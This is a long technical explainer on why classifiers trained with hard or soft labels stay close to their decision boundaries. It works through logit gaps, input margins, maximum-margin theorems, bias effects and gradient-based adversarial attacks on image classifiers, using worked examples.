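# Why hard and soft labels leave classifiers vulnerable to small input perturbations

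## Labels, logits and distance to the decision boundary

An image classifier assigns an image one class from a fixed list. During training, an optimiser adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs roughly match the labels on many example images. Neural networks trained this way classify new images accurately, but a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the predicted class. Random noise of the same strength seldom does this. Someone has to choose the change deliberately, usually by computing which direction increases the classifier's error most. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation.

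Training labels may be one cause of a classifier's vulnerability to small perturbations. A hard label puts all its weight on a single class, which rewards a network for extreme confidence, and several groups have tried softer labels as a remedy. But labels specify desired outputs, while vulnerability depends on distances between inputs, so relating the two takes a little mathematics.

### Hard and soft labels

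For a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, the hard label (or one-hot target) of a training photograph of a cat is the vector (1, 0, 0). A soft label gives some weight to more than one class.

Soft labels come from several places. Label smoothing makes them by formula: take a fraction α of the weight away from the one-hot target and spread it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and three classes, the cat photograph gets (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed the method as a guard against overfitting and overconfidence, and reported that it cut the error rate on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, by about 0.2 percentage points. In distillation the soft label is the output of another trained model, the teacher, often softened by a "temperature" that divides the teacher's logits. People can supply soft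 labels too: if eight of ten annotators vote cat and two vote dog, the label is (0.8, 0.2, 0). (A "hard-label attack" is something else entirely, an attack in which the attacker sees only the predicted class.)

To compare its output with a label, the network needs probabilities. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p:

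pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Suppose the cat photograph has logits 10, 2 and 0. The softmax gives cat a probability of 0.9996, dog 0.0003 and fox 0.00005. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, then compares p with the target vector q:

ℓ = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

With the hard label, only the cat term is nonzero, and the loss is 0.0004. The smoothed label raises the loss to 0.60 because its small weights on dog and fox multiply the logarithms of very small probabilities.

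How the loss acts on the logits follows in two lines. Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and since the entries of q sum to 1, the loss is

ℓ = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − Σₖ qₖ zₖ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is the softmax probability pₖ, and the derivative of the second is qₖ. So

∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

or prediction minus target. In the example the hard label gives a gradient of about (−0.0004, 0.0003, 0.00005), so a training step still raises the cat logit, but hardly at all. The smoothed label gives (0.066, −0.033, −0.033). It pulls the cat logit down, and more than a hundred times as strongly. The gradient vanishes only where prediction and target coincide, which a softmax output can never quite do with a hard label, so under hard labels the logits can grow without bound.

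### What the loss leaves free

The difference pₖ − qₖ depends on no input other than the training image. If a function h equals zero at every training image, adding it to the dog logit leaves every training prediction unchanged, along with the loss and its gradients with respect to the logits. Yet h can be arbitrarily steep near the cat photograph. The dog logit could stay near 2 for a long way in every direction or climb past 10 within a few grey levels, and the cross-entropy on the training set would be the same. Replacing the hard label (1, 0, 0) with the soft label (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) does not change this, because it affects which logits give a low loss at the photograph but does not constrain their slope around it.

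So far, this argument applies only to the loss, not to trained networks. A real network cannot add an arbitrary h, because its logits at all inputs depend on the same weights. Each training step therefore also changes the slopes, and the data, architecture and optimiser together select one of the many functions that fit the labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) drew the same distinction in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They observed that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that stays constant near each training point, but that standard supervised training does not specify that the chosen function should resist adversarial perturbations.

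### From logit gap to input margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie. If class 1 is the correct class, the logit gap to class j is gⱼ(x) = z₁(x) − zⱼ(x). For the cat photograph, this gap is 8 to dog and 10 to fox. The logit gap is a distance in output space, but the distance that matters for an attack is the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the input that moves it across the boundary.

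A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. To test robustness, researchers choose a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation size allowed. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack within that budget.

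For a linear classifier, logit gap and input margin have an exact relation. Let zₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the gap to

gⱼ(x + δ) = gⱼ(x) + (w₁ − wⱼ)·δ

To reach the boundary, the second term must equal −gⱼ(x). The shortest δ in the Euclidean norm that achieves this points straight against w₁ − wⱼ, and its length is

gⱼ(x) / ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖₂

The input margin is the smallest of these ratios over all wrong classes j. A large gap therefore puts the input far from the decision boundary only if the gap shrinks slowly enough as the input moves.

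In a deep network the gap is a nonlinear function of the input, and computing the exact margin is intractable. The common approximation treats the network as linear around x and replaces the weight difference with the gradient of the gap, ∇z₁(x) − ∇zⱼ(x). *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) examines a training method that penalises images for which this estimated distance is too small. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the estimate to build an attack, which moves the input to the estimated boundary, linearises again at the new point, and repeats until the class changes. The procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, but the size of any perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the margin. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, the perturbations had on average about 0.2 per cent of the Euclidean length of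 the image.

A straight-line estimate of the distance to the decision boundary assumes that the network is linear all the way there. Many networks are only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the pieces lie more densely along the direction of a gradient attack than along random directions, with the original image and its perturbed version on different pieces. Yet Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments. These findings can both hold, since a path may cross many pieces whose slopes differ little. The estimate is therefore a good guide to the size of the distance, though a poor basis for guaranteeing it.

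A guarantee has to allow for steeper ground nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtained one by following the gap along the straight path from x to x + δ. Its total change is the integral of its gradient against δ, and this cannot exceed the length of δ times the largest gradient norm Lⱼ anywhere in a ball around x. Using up a gap of gⱼ(x) therefore takes a perturbation of length at least gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ, and the predicted class cannot change within a radius of

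minⱼ gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ

provided that this radius stays inside the ball. Lⱼ is a local Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the gap can change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw the argument as a cone: start at height gⱼ(x), let the gap fall at its maximum rate Lⱼ, and see where it first hits zero. They also extended the proof to networks with ReLU units, whose gradients jump at the joins between linear pieces. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere and the bound is exact.

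The weak point is Lⱼ, because a cap that holds over the entire input space is usually far too high. Even an ideal robust classifier, flat over large regions, must change steeply somewhere between classes. Hein and Andriushchenko's local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For standard pretrained networks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues still call the available numerical bounds vacuous in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). In practice, the true margin of an ordinary network lies between a lower bound too small to be useful and an upper bound from the best attack anyone has run.

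### A budget for each pixel

Most of the tests in this literature use the maximum norm, under which every pixel value may change by up to ε and all of them may change at once. To first order, the perturbation changes the gap by the sum over pixels of (gradient entry × change). The most damaging choice moves each pixel by the full ε, down where the gradient entry is positive and up where it is negative. Every term then lowers the gap, and the total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum, the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient, takes the place of the Euclidean norm in the denominator:

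margin per pixel ≈ gⱼ(x) / Σᵢ |∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ|

In the cat example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the absolute gradient entries of the gap to dog sum to 400, a change of 8/400 = 0.02 per pixel is enough to reach the dog boundary. This is about five of the 1/255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores pixel values. A common test budget is 8/255, so the classifier would fail the test on this photograph despite its 99.96 per cent confidence. The fox boundary can be nearer or farther than the dog boundary, depending on the gradient sum for the fox gap of 10. If the sum is 250, the fox boundary lies at 10/250 = 0.04. If the sum is 1,000, it lies at 0.01, and the least probable class is the closest one.

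Small changes can reduce the gap this much largely because the image has so many pixels. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a sum of 400 means an average entry of 0.13, and each value contributes less than 0.003 to the fall in the gap. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that these contributions add up. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by εmn, even when ε is small. Noise that moves each value up or down by 0.02 at random mostly cancels. If all the entries are of equal size, it typically shifts the gap by about 0.14, whereas the chosen perturbation shifts it by 8.

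Now halve all the logits, everywhere in the input space. Halving affects the two label formats very differently and the margin not at all:

| | Original | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 10, 2, 0 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Probability of cat | 0.9996 | 0.976 |
| Loss with the hard label | 0.0004 | 0.025 |
| Loss with the smoothed label, α = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Logit gap to dog | 8 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute gradient entries | 400 | 200 |
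| Estimated margin per pixel | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last row is exactly constant because halving the logits preserves their order at every input, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The larger logits give a lower loss under the hard label and the smaller ones give a lower loss under the smoothed label, but this difference alone doesn't affect the distance from the cat image to the boundary with dog. Soft labels can enlarge margins only by changing the ratio of gap to slope.

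Within a single trained network, the logit scale is fixed, and the logit gap can indicate distance to the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ranked the 10,000 test images of the small-image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by the gap between the two largest logits and by estimated input margin. All the networks had been trained for robustness, and in all but two the rankings agreed well, with correlations up to 0.86. The result does not justify comparing gaps between differently trained networks, and it is of little use for ordinary networks, where almost every image lies close to the boundary.

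### Attacks and adversarial training

Gradient attacks look for the damaging direction by differentiating the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. By the chain rule, this gradient is Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ∇zₖ(x): for each class, the prediction minus the target is multiplied by the gradient of that class's logit, and the results are summed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by ε in a single step, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after any step that exceeds the budget, moves the image back inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points to search more widely. Both methods need a usable gradient, but for the confident cat photograph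 the factor pₖ − qₖ is at most 0.0004 in size. A network whose gradients become too small or erratic to follow can look robust when it is not, which is called gradient masking.

Researchers now prefer to test classifiers with several attacks rather than one. According to Brooks and colleagues, AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines four: two automated versions of PGD, one attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, and one that uses no gradients. Even if all four fail on an input, a stronger attack might succeed, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

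Adversarial training includes the attack in the training loop, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max problem. An inner search finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The label can remain the hard vector (1, 0, 0), but it now applies to the worst point the attack can find around the training image, so the objective also depends on the slope near that image.

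## How one-hot labels place the boundary of a linear classifier

Mathematicians can work out how hard labels affect a linear classifier through to the end of training. With two classes there is only one logit gap, g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and the bias b is a learned constant. The classifier assigns an input to class 1 if the gap is positive and to class 2 if it is negative. The direction of w sets the tilt of the decision boundary, and for a given w, b sets its position.

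### Weights that grow without end

A softmax output never reaches a one-hot target. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is larger by g, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which is 0.99995 at g = 10 and 0.999999998 at g = 20. The cross-entropy, log(1 + exp(−g)), keeps falling towards zero as g grows but never reaches it.

Suppose the training data are linearly separable, so that some w and b classify every input correctly. Doubling both w and b doubles every gap and lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Scaling them up therefore always lowers the loss further, even after the classifier has stopped making mistakes.

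*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent takes this route. The paper uses no separate bias and reverses the sign of every input from class 2, so a training input xₙ is classified correctly when w·xₙ > 0. Each training step then adds to w a positive multiple of every xₙ. If a weight vector w* separates the data, all these additions have a positive dot product with w*, so they can't cancel, and the gradient can't be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero. Both can be true only if every gap w·xₙ, and with it the length of w, grows to infinity.

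### The maximum-margin theorem

Since the length of w does not affect the boundary, what matters is the direction in which w grows. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded and ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n. As log t grows, the first term swamps the second, and w turns towards ŵ. The smallest gap under ŵ is 1, so the smallest input margin is 1/‖ŵ‖₂. The shortest such vector therefore gives the largest margin, and ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the same one that a support vector machine (SVM) computes directly.

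The theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable and that the loss is smooth and decreases to zero with an exponential tail, as the cross-entropy does. The step size must stay below a limit set by the data and the curvature of the loss. The result holds from any starting point and for all separable data sets except a set of measure zero. Soudry and colleagues also proved that with K classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy approaches the multiclass SVM.

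This happens because of the exponential tail, which makes the contribution of an input with a large gap to each weight update roughly proportional to exp(−gap). An input with a gap of 10 contributes about 7 times as much as one with a gap of 12. Once the weights have doubled, the gaps are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the inputs nearest the boundary, the support vectors, have any influence, and w becomes a weighted sum of them, which is the form of the maximum-margin solution.

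An advantage of hard labels is that, in the limit, training moves the boundary as far as possible from the closest inputs, even though the loss has no distance term. The classifier can never fully reach a one-hot target, so these inputs keep pushing the boundary away. Soft labels set a finite gap between the logits, and the push ends once the classifier reaches it.

The margin approaches its best value very slowly. After t training steps, the training loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the margin's shortfall has shrunk only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the shortfall only by about half. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 while the norm of the weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The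 error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss on them more than doubled, because larger weights increase the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes. These figures show that the logits keep growing long after training has fitted the labels, but nobody measured whether the input margin grew too.

The theorem is also specific to the Euclidean margin. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that the optimiser determines which margin is maximised. Each form of steepest descent maximises the smallest gap relative to the length of w, measured in that method's own norm. Ordinary gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, uses the ℓ₁ norm, which determines how far an attacker must change every pixel to reach the boundary.

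The linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin can be much less robust to small per-pixel changes than another classifier that separates the same data. Take an image with 101 pixel values, where the first is 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, and the other hundred are 0.1 and −0.1. The Euclidean maximum-margin solution has weights proportional to (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which gives a gap of 2 and an ℓ₁ norm of 11. A change of 2/11 ≈ 0.18 per pixel therefore reaches the boundary, whereas a classifier that uses only the first pixel withstands changes up to 1. So even when gradient descent converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution, that solution can be vulnerable to the attacks researchers usually run, which limit the change to each pixel.

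Adaptive optimisers, which scale each weight's step by its past gradients, are harder to predict. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that AdaGrad's final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not reach the maximum-margin solution on one small data set.

### The cost of learning the bias

The theorem leaves out the bias b. The usual way to include it is to append a constant 1 to every input and treat b as the weight on that constant. Gradient descent still finds a maximum-margin solution, but in the enlarged space, where it minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². The margin in the original space depends on ‖w‖ alone. Soudry and colleagues acknowledge the extra b² in a later version of their paper, and Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, worked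 out how much it can reduce that margin.

Two points are enough to see the problem. Let class 1 have one training point at (11, 1) and class 2 one at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 10, with a margin of 1 on either side. For a gap of at least 1 in the right direction at both points, the weights must satisfy

11w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 9w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ −1

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives w₁ ≥ 1, and w₁ = 1 forces w₂ + b = −10. How the −10 is split between w₂ and b affects the boundary but not the points' gaps, because both points have the same second coordinate. The best boundary has w₂ = 0 and b = −10, which gives w₁² + w₂² + b² = 101. An equal split, w₂ = b = −5, gives the smallest possible sum, 51. Gradient descent therefore approaches a solution with w₁ : w₂ : b = 1 : −5 : −5, whose margin is 1/√26 ≈ 0.20.

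An attacker can now reach the boundary from (11, 1) by moving to about (10.96, 1.19). Nearly all of this movement is in the second coordinate, which contains no information about the class. Stopping training early does not help either. The second coordinate is always 1 in the training data, like the constant input that b multiplies, so w₂ and b receive identical updates and stay equal if training starts from zero. No weights with w₂ = b can have a margin above 0.20 on these two points.

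Theorem 1 of Nar and colleagues generalises the example. Suppose that the training points are separable and that there are perpendicular directions rₖ, each of length 1, along which all of them have the same coordinate Δₖ. In geometric terms, the points lie in an affine subspace, a flat set that need not pass through the origin. Write w and B for the weights and bias that gradient descent approaches, scaled so that the smallest difference in w·x between the two classes is 2, and write γ for the best possible margin. Then the margin is at most

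1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σₖ Δₖ²)

In the example, γ = 1, B = −5 and there is a single Δ of 1, so the bound is 1/√26, exactly the margin found above.

The proof starts from the limit, where w is a weighted sum of class 1 points minus a weighted sum of class 2 points, and B is the sum of the first set of weights minus the sum of the second. Every point has the same coordinate Δₖ along rₖ, so w has the component BΔₖ in that direction. These components don't help separate the classes, so the rest of w must have length at least 1/γ. Adding the squares gives ‖w‖² ≥ 1/γ² + B² Σₖ Δₖ², and the margin is at most 1/‖w‖.

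Small changes to the two-point example show what the failure depends on. In every row of the table, training starts from zero, the weights and bias are scaled to give a gap of 1 at the nearest point, and the best possible margin is 1.

| Change to the example | Weights | Bias | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |
| Subtract the mean, (10, 1), from both points | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
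| Add a class 2 point at (−20, −2) | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |
| Set the second coordinate to 10 instead of 1 | (1, −0.99) | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| Append a constant 10 instead of 1 | (1, −0.10) | −9.90 | 0.995 |
| Use squared error with targets 1 and −1 | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |

Centring the data moves the points to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their shared coordinate is now zero, the boundary passes through the origin, and gradient descent finds the best margin.

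Centring does not always help, though. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) restates the theorem so that only the support vectors need to share a coordinate. For example, the extra point at (−20, −2) brings the mean of the data to zero, so centring changes nothing. But the point lies far from the boundary and does not affect the solution, so the margin stays at 0.20. Centring the support vectors instead would require knowing them before training.

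The theorem of Nar and colleagues is correct, but it does not show that margins get steadily worse as the dimension of the data falls. They argued from their bound that the fewer dimensions the data occupy, the more terms the sum Σₖ Δₖ² has, and the worse the margin is likely to be. This would follow if B stayed the same, but B also depends on the Δₖ. As the fourth row shows, when the shared coordinate rises from 1 to 10, Δ² grows a hundredfold but B² shrinks by a factor of about 2,500, so the margin improves. This happens because a large shared coordinate needs only a small weight to serve as the bias.

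The last two rows show that the small margin in this example comes from how the optimiser learns the bias, and that one-hot targets are not needed to produce it. Appending a constant 10 to the input lets a small weight produce a large bias, and the margin almost reaches its best value with the same hard labels and loss. Squared error, whose targets are finite, leads to the same poor boundary as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy with smoothed labels does too, because the weights and bias all settle at the same multiple of their values in the first row.

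More broadly, Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that squared error and cross-entropy lead gradient descent to equivalent solutions in certain models with more parameters than data, according to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (2024). Despite their paper's title, Nar and colleagues wrote that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy and that other common losses would probably have the same problem.

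### The last layer of a network

The final layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs, called features, are the outputs of the penultimate layer. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly to this layer if the features stop changing during training and are linearly separable. Nar and colleagues argued that the bias problem also arises in the final layer, because the features occupy few dimensions.

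They proved that the features of all images lie on a single line in the special case where the penultimate layer is linear and its weights start at zero, because each update to that layer is then a multiple of one fixed vector. For a more realistic test, they trained a four-layer convolutional network with ReLU units on two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent with momentum, the features lay in two dimensions. With Adam, or with batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's signals during training), 20 of the 84 dimensions accounted for almost all the variance.

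This evidence doesn't establish what the theorem requires. The extra term in the bound comes from the shared coordinates Δₖ, which are zero if the features lie on a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. The proof for the linear layer gives such a line. Perturbed images also produce features on that line, so the attacker can't exploit weights perpendicular to it. In the ReLU network, the features could lie in a flat set that doesn't pass through the origin, but counting dimensions can't establish this.

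Experiments with low-rank images also give reason to doubt that low rank is harmful in itself. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used low-rank representations to obtain better robustness guarantees on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) reports that training on low-rank images raised robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

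These findings do not refute the bias argument, because they concern the rank of images, whereas Nar and colleagues measured the rank of features. Nar and colleagues also pointed out that projecting inputs onto the data's subspace can help, because it removes the directions in which useless weights would matter. On this reading, low-rank data are dangerous only when the classifier can respond to changes that take an input out of that subspace.

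### Differential training

Nar and colleagues' remedy, differential training, removes the bias from the loss. Instead of single points it uses pairs, with xᵢ from class 1 and yⱼ from class 2, and minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − yⱼ)))

Any coordinate that the two classes share cancels in the difference. In the two-point example the only difference is (2, 0), so if training starts from zero, w can grow only along the first axis. Nar and colleagues proved that for separable data, gradient descent on this loss converges to the maximum-margin direction in the original space. The bias is then set by placing the threshold halfway between the closest points of the two classes. A data set with N points in each class has N² pairs, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments a few per cent of the pairs were enough to match the usual test accuracy.

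Applying the same loss to the features of a neural network, however, did not produce a large margin at the input. The margin again depends on the ratio of gap to slope, and the loss controls the distances between features but not how fast the features change as the image changes. If the earlier layers can stretch a small change in the image a hundredfold, a margin of 1 between features may correspond to a margin of only 0.01 between images, even if the boundary in the last layer is perfect.

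Nar and colleagues therefore switched to a squared loss on pairs, (w·φ(xᵢ) − w·φ(yⱼ) − 1)², where φ(x) stands for the features of image x. This loss is zero when the difference between the two outputs is exactly 1, so the outputs no longer need to grow forever. The researchers suggested that the squared loss worked better partly because gradient descent on it tends to settle on functions with gentler slopes.

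The experiment compared cross-entropy training with differential training on the plane and horse images of CIFAR-10, using a four-layer convolutional network. Both methods reached zero training error, and test accuracy was 93.65 per cent with cross-entropy and 94.65 per cent with differential training. Small PGD perturbations fooled the cross-entropy network on many images, while the differentially trained network usually required much larger ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation, gave the same ranking. The differentially trained network was also about as robust on test images as on training images.

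Differential training replaces the cross-entropy with a squared loss, single images with pairs, and an unreachable target with a finite one, so it is hard to tell which change explains its success. In later work, Nar and Sastry compared squared error with the cross-entropy. On a two-dimensional problem, a small network had consistently larger margins when trained with squared error, across six random starts. But when they trained a four-layer network on planes and horses, neither loss gave large margins on test images. Squared error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the success of differential training. Nar and Sastry then proposed a different remedy, which perturbs the signals in every layer during training.

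The 2019 paper's claim that differential training "removes adversarial examples" is stronger than these tests support. They covered only two classes, planes and horses. In their own paper, Nar and Sastry defended using two classes because this is the simplest case for analysing robustness and has critical uses, such as medical diagnosis, but neither reason shows that the results carry over to more classes. Both attacks also rely on the network's gradients, so gradient masking could account for some of the apparent robustness. Testing the method on all ten classes with AutoAttack would be a much stronger check.

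## Why networks trained on one-hot labels end up close to their boundary

In a linear classifier, the weights are the slope of the logit gap, so when the gap is large relative to the weights, even the nearest inputs are far from the boundary. This relationship is weaker in a network with a hidden layer. Gradient descent on hard labels still enlarges the gap relative to the weights, but the boundary can end up much closer to the training inputs than it needs to be.

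### Small weights, steep slopes

The simplest network with a hidden layer computes the gap between two classes as

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each term is a neuron, which is active only when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. An active neuron moves the gap towards class 1 if vⱼ is positive and towards class 2 if vⱼ is negative. Let yᵢ be 1 if the training input xᵢ is from class 1 and −1 if it is from class 2. The network then classifies xᵢ correctly when yᵢf(xᵢ) > 0.

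Doubling every weight and bias multiplies f by four and leaves the boundary where it was. As in the linear case, hard labels make the weights grow without end, and only their direction affects the boundary. Lyu and Li in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020 worked out which directions are possible under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights turn towards a stationary point of the problem

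minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

where θ contains all the weights and biases. This is the maximum-margin problem again, except that "margin" now means the gap relative to the size of θ. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

The distance to the boundary depends on the slope of f, which at an input x is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active neurons. The slope therefore depends on which neurons are active and whether their weight vectors reinforce one another, neither of which can be determined from the size of θ.

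Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) give an example in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. The training set has 10,000 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class. Input i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The network has one neuron per input, with wⱼ = 2xⱼ/10,000, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. On each training input, one neuron outputs 1, and the others output 0 because their pre-activations are −1. A perturbation must have length at least 50 to turn off the active neuron or turn on another.

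Now halve the weights wⱼ and set the biases to zero. The active neuron still outputs 1, but the others now receive exactly 0, so the slightest push can wake them. A small step towards all 5,000 inputs of the other class wakes 5,000 neurons at once. Each contributes very little, but together they bring the boundary to within 1.41 of the input. Merging all the neurons of a class into one, whose weight vector is the sum of theirs, brings it closer still:

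| | One neuron per input, bias −1 | One neuron per input, no bias | One neuron per class, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at every training input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest possible ‖θ‖² | 20,004 | 200 | 2.83 |
| Gap divided by ‖θ‖² | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Distance to the boundary | 50 | 1.41 | 1 |

(The second row uses the cheapest scaling of each network, since multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by a constant and dividing vⱼ by it does not change f.)

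From the first column to the last, the margin relative to the weights grows about 7,000-fold, while the distance to the boundary shrinks from 50 to 1. A large margin relative to the weights does guarantee some distance, because the slope can never exceed ½‖θ‖². The last network's boundary must therefore be at least 2 × 0.35 ≈ 0.7 away. But this is only a minimum, and the first network's boundary is much farther away than its own lower bound.

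### One perturbation for every training input

Vardi and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond this example. They consider m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, and first show that a robust network exists if the dot product of every two different inputs is at most cd in absolute value, for some constant c below 1. Randomly drawn inputs meet this condition easily. In 10,000 dimensions, where inputs have length 100, the dot product of two random inputs is typically around 100 in absolute value, compared with 10,000 for an input with itself.

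With c = 1/2, the robust network has weights wⱼ = 4xⱼ/d and biases of −3. An input's own neuron receives 4 − 3 = 1, and every other neuron receives at most 2 − 3 = −1. In 10,000 dimensions, each weight vector has length 0.04, so a perturbation of length 12.5 changes what any neuron receives by at most 0.5. That is too little to switch any neuron on or off, so the network withstands every perturbation up to that length.

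Training does not lead to this network. At a stationary point, the weights and bias of every neuron must satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ

The multiplier λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless the gap at input i is exactly 1 in the right direction. The factor sᵢⱼ is 1 if input i activates neuron j, 0 if it does not, and between 0 and 1 at the threshold. Each weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and the bias is the sum of the same coefficients. In the robust network, the only coefficient of neuron j is 4/10,000, so its bias would have to be 0.0004, but it is −3. The large negative biases that keep the other neurons inactive therefore violate the conditions that training approaches.

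These conditions also reveal a direction in which every training input is vulnerable. Let u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the class 1 inputs minus the sum of the class 2 inputs, and let p be the largest dot product, in size, between two different inputs. The proof moves a class 1 input against u and follows the gap:

1. The gap starts at exactly 1. If it were larger, the input's multiplier would be zero, and the gap would have to come entirely from overlaps with other inputs, which are too small to produce it.
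2. Every neuron with positive vⱼ receives less as the input moves, or at least no more. In wⱼ·u, each training input contributes d through its product with itself and loses at most p for each of the others, and the theorem assumes few enough inputs for d to win.
3. Every neuron with negative vⱼ receives more. Some of these neurons may be silent at first, but the stationarity conditions limit how far below the threshold they can be, so a short first stretch brings them all up to it.
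4. From there on, any further movement lowers the gap. The negative neurons must be strong enough to produce a gap of −1 on the class 2 inputs, which puts a minimum on how fast the gap falls. A second stretch of limited length takes it from 1 to −1.

The same perturbation with its sign reversed flips every class 2 input. Because u depends only on the training data, it works for networks of any width and starting point, as long as training fits the data. In real networks, a single perturbation has also been observed to fool a classifier on many images, and perturbations made for one network often fool others.

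If the classes are of similar size, the length of the perturbation is of order √(d/m). When the inputs are nearly orthogonal and m grows in proportion to d, this length stays of order 1 as d grows. In 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands perturbations of length 12.5, while the trained network can fail under a perturbation whose length is of order 1.

"Order 1" omits constants that matter at this size. The theorem covers at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) inputs, or about 3,300 if they are exactly orthogonal. For that many inputs in two equal classes, the perturbation constructed in the proof has length 8.7, still well below the 50 that a robust network can withstand on orthogonal inputs. But for random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem covers only about a dozen, and the proof's perturbation has length about 200, twice that of an input. For random data, the theorem becomes informative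 only in far higher dimensions.

It also covers only two-layer, two-class networks trained to the limit by gradient flow, and it concerns only the training inputs. One extension allows any number of training inputs, as long as those with a gap of exactly 1 meet the conditions, but it is hard to know in advance when they will.

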